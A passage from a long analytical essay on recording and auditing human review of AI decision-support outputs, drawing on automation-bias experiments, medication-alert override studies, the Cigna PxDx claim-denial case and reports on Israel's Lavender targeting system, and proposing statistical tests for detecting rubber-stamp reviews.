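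| Place | Advantages | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's chart | Later clinicians can see it; the patient can learn that AI was involved | A rejected flag is easy to find, and jurors may mistake it for a diagnosis |
| Technical files only | Keeps the exact output, version and times without cluttering the notes | A court can still order disclosure, and the chart's silence may look like concealment |
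| Nowhere | No rejected flag for a claimant to use | Possible penalties for destroying evidence; no answer to a rerun with newer software |

Keeping no record is the worst of these choices, even for the radiologist. It removes the evidence that the tool made the same mistake and prevents the hospital from working out its own error rates. American courts generally punish the loss of evidence only if someone should have expected a lawsuit at the time. Deleting records on a fixed schedule is therefore safer than deleting selected cases, but it still leaves the radiologist without the evidence.

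Keeping information in technical files does not put it out of claimants' reach either, since Vargas and later cases let them obtain data that hospitals do not count as part of the medical record. A hospital's internal safety review may have legal protection that these files lack. The strongest argument for keeping model versions and thresholds in technical files is that the chart is for treating the patient, and a doctor looking for the diagnosis should not have to read through such details.

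It is probably best to divide the material between the chart and the technical log. The software would automatically add one line to the chart, recording that the radiologist used an AI tool and what result it displayed. The log would hold everything else, under an identifier that also appears in the chart. A claimant could then see from the chart that there is a log to request, and could more easily meet New York's test.

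This leaves open whether radiologists should explain in the chart why they rejected a flag. Shaheen is a reason for a department to agree on one practice. If most of its radiologists write a sentence explaining each rejection and one does not, a court may count the omission against that radiologist, even if the hospital's rules made the explanation optional.

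## How being recorded changes an operator's reliance on the AI

Operators who know that someone may later read the decision log might check the AI's output more carefully, or they might choose whichever answer would be easier to defend. Psychologists have mostly studied this in terms of accountability, by telling some people in an experiment that they will have to explain their performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

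### The flight-simulator experiments

Much of the early work used a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid still raised the total number of correct responses from about 84 to 89.

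Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the same kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what they had to justify. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability for something narrower, such as response speed, did not reduce these errors. A hospital that uses its log mainly to measure how fast radiologists read scans should therefore not expect the log to make them check the AI more carefully.

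Accountability may affect professionals less than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in modern cockpits, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Perhaps the experimenters' instructions added little because airline pilots already have to answer for every flight.

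Of these experiments, the one by Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, most closely resembles a targeting cell. They gave 52 students a simulated combat identification task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid only when they were not held accountable. Soldiers might respond more like the pilots than like these students.

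In both student experiments, a researcher was present as an authority figure. For *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a simulation with a computer-controlled partner and no such figure present. He told half that he would interview them and the other half that he was collecting no data. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to be the published version, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) found that players who expected an interview took more time and shared more with the AI. The comparison is fairly close to one between a logged and an unlogged system, although the prospect of an interview could explain the whole effect. Wilkins also notes that most such experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effects last. This matters for a hospital whose log may run for years, because staff may stop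 thinking about it within weeks.

### Judging the process or the outcome

In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock distinguished process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where only the result counts. Under outcome accountability, a radiologist who signed a healthy patient's report without looking at the scan would be judged well, while one who carefully examined every slice but missed an almost invisible bleed would be judged badly. Process accountability would reverse both judgments.

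Lerner and Tetlock concluded that process accountability is more likely to make people weigh the evidence carefully. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability also works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that opinion, and those who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that support it.

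Process accountability does not always produce better decisions. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with over a thousand participants, people judged on outcomes were more accurate than people judged on process, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters can learn from their results, whereas a radiologist may never find out what happened to most patients.

A log supports process accountability because it records what the operator opened and for how long. It also meets the condition about timing, since operators know about it in advance. But people usually read a log because something has gone wrong, which makes their judgment prone to hindsight bias. So a hospital that wants to judge the process must also review decisions that turned out well.

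### Experiments in which others could see the reliance

Few experiments test logging itself. In the closest recent one, *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. Each worker chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would evaluate the workers, and 30% of them would be offered more work at double pay. In the control group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy. In the other groups, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

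Making this visible reduced switching from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to switch. They used less of the advice that would have helped them. This happened even though every worker knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate that worker would be in another session with the same AI.

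The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate each other, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended on picking an accurate colleague.

Scrutiny can reduce people's reliance on an AI even when it doesn't affect their pay. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people a similar task and paid a bonus only for accuracy. Half of them knew that a researcher would review their use of the AI in a short video call at the end. Their AI use was 4.5 percentage points lower than the others', and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

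Financial incentives for correct answers worked better. In an experiment with 853 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with money at stake overrode the AI more often and were more often correct. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested several incentive schemes on 180 people and found that the schemes reduced over-reliance and improved how well person and AI performed together. In all these experiments, people relied less on the AI when more was at stake, but their accuracy fell when they worried about looking dependent on it. Ranking radiologists by how often they agree with the AI could therefore make their readings less accurate.

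The most relevant clinical experiment is Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). In it, 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. Three groups read a statement about who was responsible for the diagnosis and saw matching prompts as they worked. The last column of the table gives the average gap, from 0 to 1, between a physician's confidence and whether the diagnosis was correct, so lower is better.

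| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Responsibility prompts when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible changed almost nothing, which fits the result with pilots. Prompts shown when a physician disagreed with the AI helped, and physicians who saw them changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. In this case, better judgement came with greater use of the AI.

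With only 24 physicians per group, the gain of 12.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points. The prompts also differed in both wording and timing, so either could explain the result. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might start to ignore such prompts. They did not test whether physicians behave differently when a log records their answers.

### Defensive agreement

Overrides often point to faults in the AI, so logging software may require a reason only when the operator overrides it. Disagreeing then takes effort and leaves a written record of a personal choice, while agreeing takes one click. This can lead to defensive agreement, in which operators who doubt the AI's output accept it anyway to protect themselves.

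Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is right about a scan, and that either mistake would harm the patient equally. The radiologist expects 100 points of personal trouble for wrongly overriding the AI but only 70 for wrongly agreeing with it, because the AI would have made the same mistake. The mock jurors' verdicts on the missed brain bleed differed by a similar ratio depending on whether the AI had found it. Writing a reason takes 5 points of effort.

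| Reason required for | Expected cost of agreeing | Expected cost of overriding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 0.6 × 70 = 42 | 0.4 × 100 + 5 = 45 | Agree |
| Both | 0.6 × 70 + 5 = 47 | 0.4 × 100 + 5 = 45 | Override |
| Neither | 0.6 × 70 = 42 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Override |

With reasons required only for overrides, a radiologist who thinks the AI is probably wrong does better by agreeing with it. In general, overriding is cheaper only when the chance that the AI is right is below:

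p* = (A − c) / (A + O)

Here A is the loss from wrongly agreeing, O is the loss from wrongly overriding, and c is the extra effort of overriding. In the example, p* is 65/170, or 38%. The radiologist would have to be at least 62% sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it, although an override is better for the patient at anything above 50%.

This calculation leaves out the radiologist's concern for the patient. If harming the patient counts for another 300 points whichever mistake causes it, p* rises to 365/770, or 47%, and the radiologist needs to be only about 53% sure. Defensive agreement should therefore mostly affect close calls, unless operators care much more about blame than about the person their decision affects.

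Interviews suggest that clinicians do think about such consequences. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting the acceptance or rejection of an AI recommendation would affect their liability. Physicians interviewed about psychiatric care for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's. That fear has some basis in the United States, where experiments have found lay jurors more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). Almog also cites a study of courts by Albright, which suggests that an algorithm's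 recommendation may protect a judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that military software can become a "moral buffer" between operators and the harm they do, especially if the operators see the software as a legitimate authority. An officer who accepts a target because the system recommended it may then feel less responsible and be harder to blame.

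By contrast, the 22 healthcare professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) expected to be personally liable for following AI advice. All ten physicians in the 2025 interviews also worried about relying on the AI uncritically, which could itself be negligent. These interviews are evidence of clinicians' worries, but they can't show that a particular log design makes anyone accept a wrong recommendation.

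Stricter liability may not always make physicians more cautious about AI either. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how physicians use a tool that may be less accurate for some patients than for others. In the model, when liability is low, physicians use the tool too much for these patients because they are paid for using it. At intermediate levels, fear of liability makes them use it too little. When liability is high, the developer responds by making the tool equally accurate for both groups, and physicians overuse it again. No experiment has confirmed this pattern.

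### Requiring reasons for agreement too

A defender of written reasons could argue that the bias comes from requiring them for only one choice, either accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, advises clinicians to record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one. The reason should be more than that the system produced it. This advice comes from an opinion article by Sokol, not an experiment.

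Symmetrical recording removes the difference in effort. In the example, it makes overriding the better choice for the operator, but it raises p* only to 70/170, or 41%. The rest of the bias comes from people who blame a wrong override more than a wrong agreement, and changing the form may not change their minds. The new form might help a little, since a jury that reads "agreed because the AI found nothing" may be less forgiving than one that sees only a tick.

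The freelance workers' behaviour also counts against this argument. The specialist saw a percentage, which showed both how often workers had switched and how often they had not. Workers still moved away from the AI because they expected the specialist to disapprove of reliance. Many physicians may expect the same of their colleagues. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. A radiologist who expects a jury to read the log may therefore lean towards agreeing with the AI, while one who expects the head of department to read it may lean towards disagreeing.

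Requiring a reason for every decision also takes staff time. At ten seconds each, 400 decisions a day would take 67 minutes. It is probably better to keep the override reason optional and have the software request a reason for a random 5% of decisions (20 a day), whether the operator agreed with the AI or overrode it. Operators then could not avoid a request by agreeing with the AI.

### Recording the operator's judgement first

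A more ambitious remedy is to record the operator's judgement before showing the AI's output. In the missed haemorrhage case, the viewer would have hidden the 4% score until the radiologist had entered a provisional finding, such as "no haemorrhage, fairly sure", and the log had saved it. After seeing the score, the radiologist could have confirmed or changed the finding. If the first entry had been "possible bleed" and the signed report had said "no haemorrhage", an investigator would have good evidence that the score influenced the radiologist.

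Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also suggests that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Almog cites an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted an algorithm's advice more often if they received it before forming their own view. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests one reason this matters. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, ten readers in Britain's health service found a median of 71% of the cancers without AI, but only 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary practice may be smaller. Even so, a reader who looks before seeing the AI's all-clear has a better chance of noticing a cancer it missed.

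People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still give up a correct one afterwards. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's accuracy in reading X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. Assuming those effects stayed the same at every error rate, the feedback would reduce students' overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 58% of the time. Committing to a first answer therefore did not fully protect people from bad advice, but the advice still helped on average.

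Sánchez recommends teaching clinicians to list possible diagnoses themselves before consulting an AI, but says nobody has evaluated whether this improves diagnosis. In Liu and Wu's experiment, every physician gave a first diagnosis, but the groups' final accuracy still varied from about 50% to 72%, so accuracy also depends on what happens after the AI's answer appears.

The opposite risk is anchoring, where people stick too closely to their first answer and reject good advice. In Almog's video-call experiment, participants who did not expect a review switched in 79% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so a first answer usually did not stop them from switching. Those who expected a review switched less often and were less accurate. Both of Almog's experiments resemble judgement-first recording in which someone later examines the changes. A hospital that introduces it should therefore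 label the first entry "provisional" and promise not to count changed answers against anyone, because a radiologist may otherwise defend a poor first reading to avoid looking indecisive.

The added time depends on how much the radiologist has to do. If the first entry takes 20 seconds, a radiologist who reads sixty scans in a night loses 20 minutes, and a department with 400 decisions a day loses over two hours. A complete second reading would take much longer. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Requiring radiologists to also read every mammogram without AI could undo much of that reduction in workload.

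Departments could save time by hiding the AI's output at first in only a random 5% of routine cases. For 400 decisions a day, this would take about seven minutes, and the department could measure how often the AI's output changes its radiologists' minds and whether the changes are improvements. However, the log would have only a 5% chance of containing the operator's first judgement for any particular accident. Radiologists might also read more carefully when they notice that the AI's output is missing, which would make their unaided readings look better than usual.

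### Decisions made in seconds

Judgement-first recording is unsuitable when the operator has only seconds to act. The crew of a missile-defence battery cannot stop to enter a provisional opinion while a missile is approaching, and hiding the system's warning until they did would be dangerous. In other cases the operator has no earlier judgement to record. The BEACON alarm in Bern, for example, may be what first prompts a doctor to look at the patient.

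For these decisions, the organisation has to rely on the log's automatic entries. It can test unaided judgement separately, in a simulator where nobody is at risk.

People could take longer over some decisions they now make quickly, such as choosing a fixed target like the school in Minab. An analyst could have described the building from satellite images before seeing its label in the target database. If the analyst had written "possibly a school", the mismatch with the label would have been a reason to suspend the target. An analyst with only minutes for each target might still have missed the fence that separated the school from the naval compound.

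## Checking whether the logged reviews were real

A signature looks the same whether or not the operator examined the case, so an auditor needs other ways to tell whether a review was real, preferably before an accident happens.

### How entries become empty

Approvals logged without a real review often come from ordinary attempts to save time. One-click approval makes agreeing easier than overriding. Software that lets operators approve a page of fifty cases at once makes the problem worse, because the log then contains fifty approvals for at most one decision.

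Operators who must choose a reason from a menu may pick whichever item is quickest to select. A hospital can test for this by shuffling the items. If operators choose the top item 45% of the time regardless of which reason it is, many of the logged reasons reflect only the item's position in the menu.

Operators may also leave the reasons until the end of the shift. For example, an operator might enter forty reasons between 17:50 and 17:58, an average of 12 seconds each, including some for decisions made early that morning. These reasons may be honest, but they were written from memory.

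Targets for override rates can make the record unreliable. A maximum encourages operators to accept outputs they doubt, and a minimum encourages them to reject a few they see nothing wrong with.

### Override reasons in medication alerts

The best evidence on override reasons comes from hospital software that warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Most of this software follows fixed rules and is not AI in today's sense, but the doctor's task is similar.

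*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two and a half years of alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts, or 95%. The software asked for a reason each time. In 37.7% of overrides the entry was "no overridden reason selected", and in 43.4% it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. So 81% of the entries contained no reason. Doctors typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of that text was nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

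Even so, when two clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 of these overrides against the patients' records, they judged 79% appropriate. For alerts about a new drug allergy, where a mistake can be fatal, they judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. An auditor would have had almost no help from the log in telling which overrides were appropriate.

A reason can also sound informative but still need checking. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). Doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate. If the log links a promise to monitor to later orders, an auditor can easily check whether the doctor kept it, for example by looking for the blood test.

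Forcing doctors to respond does not solve the problem. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared when the doctor opened the chart, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. For 650 of those overrides (88%), the reason was a promise to do something later, such as repeating the measurement or talking to the patient. Samal and colleagues consider these reasons for waiting clinically sensible, which is plausible, but the entries alone don't show whether anyone kept the promises.

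Doctors deferred another 15% of the alerts. They could defer without giving a reason, and the researchers suggest that some may have done so as a workaround. The typed comments included "x" and a complaint, in capitals, that the alert stopped the doctor from starting a visit. Other comments were useful, such as a note that the patient's blood pressure was excellent at home.

Some doctors also appear to have overridden an alert and then done what it recommended, which an auditor who counted only clicks would have recorded as a disagreement. Doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendation in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not see them, but they signed few of those orders in the alert itself.

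### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the diagnosis on a claim justified the treatment under the company's coverage policies. The system sent claims that failed this check to a company doctor, who could approve the denial. PxDx may be too simple to count as AI, but the doctor is in the same position as anyone who signs off on a machine's recommendation.

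*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records.

Even without the timings, the monthly count limits how long a doctor could have spent on each claim. Twenty working days of eight hours contain 576,000 seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had 9.6 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the law firm that later sued Cigna concluded that the doctors must have confirmed the algorithm's decisions in bulk. If so, the average is hard to interpret, because a doctor who spends one minute on a batch of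 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim whether they looked at several of them or none.

Axios also reports that around 80% of appealed denials were later reversed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because customers with strong cases are more likely to appeal and an appeal can add information the first reviewer did not have.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, but it offers no other figure. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Its better argument is that a claim without the diagnosis a policy requires needs little study. That may be true, but then the doctor's signature is not evidence of the medical judgement that the plaintiffs say Cigna had promised them.

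The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is still undecided. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let two others proceed, one for breach of the insurer's duty to its members under federal law and one under California's unfair competition law. As Courthouse News points out, such a ruling tests only whether a claim is plausible. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to sue on behalf of a larger class, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027, so it may be another year before a court decides how long the doctors really spent.

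Recording review times can make reviews worse. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a former medical director there, said she had been catching errors in patients' files, such as the wrong name or body part, and that her bosses told her to work faster or risk being fired. If her account is right, Cigna used data that could have helped it detect rushed reviews to demand faster ones.

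### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, a system that it said the Israeli army had used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. An unnamed source, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. A source quoted by Common Dreams said that officers at first checked whether the machine was confused but later came to rely on it. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts.

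The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorists, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a fuller reply, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said its rules require an analyst to examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and an operational commander to decide on the strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. It said it was "completely false" that these tools select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. The reply gives no review times and does not address the 20-second figure.

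The two accounts could both be accurate, because the army describes its rules and the source describes one person's practice. They are equally weak evidence of how the army worked in practice, since the source is one unnamed person and people may not have followed the rules.

The 20-second review may also have been one of several steps. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had then studied each of the 37,000 people it recommended. At half an hour each, that would take 18,500 hours, or less than three weeks for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review the whole list in about 206 hours. An intelligence source quoted in The Conversation said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", but that depends on how many analysts the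 army assigned and how soon it wanted the targets.

Outsiders can't resolve this. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is difficult to establish such a system's role in a particular use of force without privileged access. If the army logged which files each officer opened, for how long, and how many targets they rejected, it could test the source's claim itself.

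### Counting the corrections

An auditor with access to the log can start by estimating how many of the AI's errors a real reviewer would have corrected:

expected corrections = N × e × c

Here N is the number of cases, e is the AI's error rate, and c is the share of errors that a real reviewer catches. If the AI is wrong in 5% of 500 cases and a real reviewer catches 80% of errors, the log should contain about 20 corrections (500 × 0.05 × 0.8), and the number would usually fall between 12 and 29. A real reviewer would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of making 3 or fewer corrections, so a log with only 3 is strong evidence of nominal review.

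This conclusion depends on the two assumed rates. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, a real reviewer would make about 4 corrections, so 3 would be unremarkable. The test would then flag a careful reviewer as negligent because the AI made few errors. The assumed catch rate may also be too high. The British mammography readers who worked with AI were certainly reviewing the images, yet they found a median of only 39% of the cancers it had missed. At that rate, a real reviewer would make about 10 corrections on average, and 3 or fewer about 1% of the time.

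A vendor's published error rate may not hold for these cases, so specialists should recheck a random sample of them without seeing the AI's output. If they find 15 AI errors in 300 cases, the AI's true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Even at 3%, a reviewer who actually checks the cases and catches 80% of errors would make about 12 corrections. The chance that such a reviewer would make 3 or fewer is about 1 in 500.

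Reviewers can easily cheat the test if it counts every override. If they know that the auditor expects 20 overrides, they could reject 20 cases at random, and on average only one would be a real AI error. The auditor should therefore count only the overrides that a specialist confirms.

### When the override rate falls

Managers often track the override rate over time because they can do so without specialists. A fall could mean that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. In the invented example below, a department handles 1,000 cases each year, and rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong decision.

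| | First year | Second year, better AI | Second year, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| AI errors that staff correct | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that staff reject | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 140 | 70 | 160 |

The override rate halves in both versions of the second year, but the number of wrong decisions halves in one and rises in the other.

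Sometimes the override rate falls without any change in the AI or the staff. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* that their method cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and describe this as a gain in clinicians' acceptance. The researchers had a language model diagnose 6,689 old cases of heart disease from hospital records, and a formula, not clinicians, decided which diagnoses counted as overridden.

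The formula combined the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the patient's record, and the length of the text. For diagnoses that the model itself rated as clearly explained, the score was:

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

A score below 0.55 counted as an override. Suppose the model gives a diagnosis of suitable length (1.0) with a confidence of 0.9, but its similarity to the true diagnosis is only 0.1. The score is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68, so the diagnosis counts as accepted. With a threshold of 0.70, it would have counted as an override.

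The researchers reached 33.29% by repeatedly adjusting such weights and thresholds, so the fall is not evidence that anyone made better decisions or deferred to the AI. The researchers plan to compare the formula with real physicians' overrides. An auditor who sees a similar fall in a hospital's log should first check whether somebody changed the threshold or the definition of an override.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. EHRIntelligence reports that doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode all 37,100 alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems. Reviewers found that only 12.5% of those alerts were appropriate, and that 90.5% of the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, with the share of appropriate overrides ranging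 from 29.4% to 100%.

### Comparing review time with the reading required

Another test compares the time a reviewer spent with the minimum time needed to read the material. Suppose a target file has a 300-word summary and four images. At 250 words a minute, the summary takes 72 seconds, and five seconds for each image adds 20, so the minimum is 92 seconds. Someone who approved the file after 20 seconds can't have read all of it. If the rules only required the reviewer to check that the target was male, 20 seconds was enough, and whoever wrote the rules is at fault.

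Auditors should look at the share of reviews shorter than the minimum time rather than the average review time. If 450 reviews took 5 seconds each and 50 took 200 seconds each, the average would be 24.5 seconds, even though 90% of the reviews took only 5 seconds.

A short review time can be a false alarm. The analyst may have read the file that morning or discussed it at a briefing, and an experienced reader may skip standard paragraphs. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should check whether the file was opened earlier and ask who else had read it. Setting the minimum review time by timing a few experts who do the task quickly but correctly also helps avoid false alarms.

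A review can pass this test and still be wrong. In the case of the missed haemorrhage, the radiologist displayed 29 slices in 60 seconds, about two seconds per slice, which is quick but possible.

Staff who know the minimum review time can pass the test by leaving the file open while they do something else. If 300 of 500 approvals took between 92 and 95 seconds, staff have probably learned the minimum. Software that disables the "approve" button for 92 seconds would produce the same pattern without making anyone read. The test is therefore good for finding files that were approved too quickly to have been read, but passing it is poor evidence that someone read the file.

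### Seeding known errors

The most direct test is to insert wrong recommendations and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapon.

Suppose a department seeds 30 errors and its reviewers catch 9, or 30%. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for it:

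(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.3), n is the number of seeded errors (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 17% to 48%. Even the upper end is far below the 80% that the auditor expected of a real reviewer. With 100 seeded errors and the same share caught, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%.

These numbers describe the department, and applying them to individuals would be unfair. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors still has about a 10% chance of catching one or none of three seeded errors. Among ten such reviewers, each given three seeded errors, the chance that at least one catches one or none is about two in three.

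The result also depends on the choice of errors. Very subtle ones make careful reviewers look negligent, while obvious ones can be caught at a glance. The best errors to use are ones the AI made in the past, provided that the reviewers haven't seen them. If the added errors are too frequent, reviewers might notice and become unusually suspicious. Adding 30 errors to 500 ordinary cases would raise the AI's error rate from 5% to about 10%, but adding them to 5,000 cases would raise it by less than one percentage point.

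Reviewers can game the test if they learn to recognise the seeds, perhaps from an odd patient number or a colleague's warning. Knowing that seeds exist may make them more careful with every case, which is good for patients, but only if the seeds stay hard to spot. The auditor could also drop seeds that gave an awkward result. To prevent this, the auditor can list the seeds in advance and deposit the list's fingerprint with an outside body, as for a hash chain.

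In live care, a seeded error that reviewers miss could affect a patient. If the hospital had altered the AI's output on 30 real scans, reviewers would have let 21 wrong results through. The software could reveal each seeded error before the report takes effect, but patients' safety would then depend on that step never failing. A hospital should instead use old scans with known diagnoses, under fictional names, and block their reports from reaching any real patient's record. Reading 30 such scans at two minutes each takes an hour, so they should not appear when real emergencies are waiting.

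Nobody should seed errors in a live targeting system. An approved seed could lead to a strike, and someone might copy it into another database without the mark that identifies it as false. The wrong label on the school in Minab remained after several reviews of the building. Armed forces can seed errors in exercises that use past nominations and have no connection to weapons or operational databases. The results will be less realistic, because analysts know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

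### Combining the tests

The three tests fail in different ways, so a combination of results is more informative than any one of them.

| Confirmed corrections | Review times | Seeded errors caught | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too few | Mostly below the minimum | Few | Nominal review |
| Far too few | Mostly above the minimum | Most | The AI makes fewer errors than the auditor assumed |
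| Far too few | Mostly above the minimum | Few | Reviewers look, but trust the AI too much or lack the information to see its errors |
| As expected | Mostly below the minimum | Most | The minimum is too high, or people read the files elsewhere |

The timing test uses entries already in the log, so an organisation can run it every month. Counting confirmed corrections takes some of the specialists' time, and seeding takes the most preparation, so it makes sense to reserve seeding for departments where the other results look wrong.

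Before blaming the reviewers, the auditor should check whether they had time for a real review. Reading 500 target files at 92 seconds each takes almost 13 hours. If a single analyst received all 500 in a ten-hour shift, some of the reviews must have been nominal, and the main responsibility lies with whoever set the workload.

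## Deciding who may read the record and for what purpose

An auditor can use the log to detect reviews done in name only, but a manager can use the same entries to rank staff by speed, so only rules about access can allow the audit and prevent the ranking.

### How a safety log becomes a staff ranking

A log's purpose can change without any new equipment. Suppose the hospital in the missed haemorrhage case sets up its log to investigate accidents. A year later, a manager who is short of radiologists asks the IT staff for each one's average reading time. The figures go into annual appraisals and then into bonuses, and a radiologist who is the slowest two years running loses their contract. The former medical director at Cigna described similar pressure.

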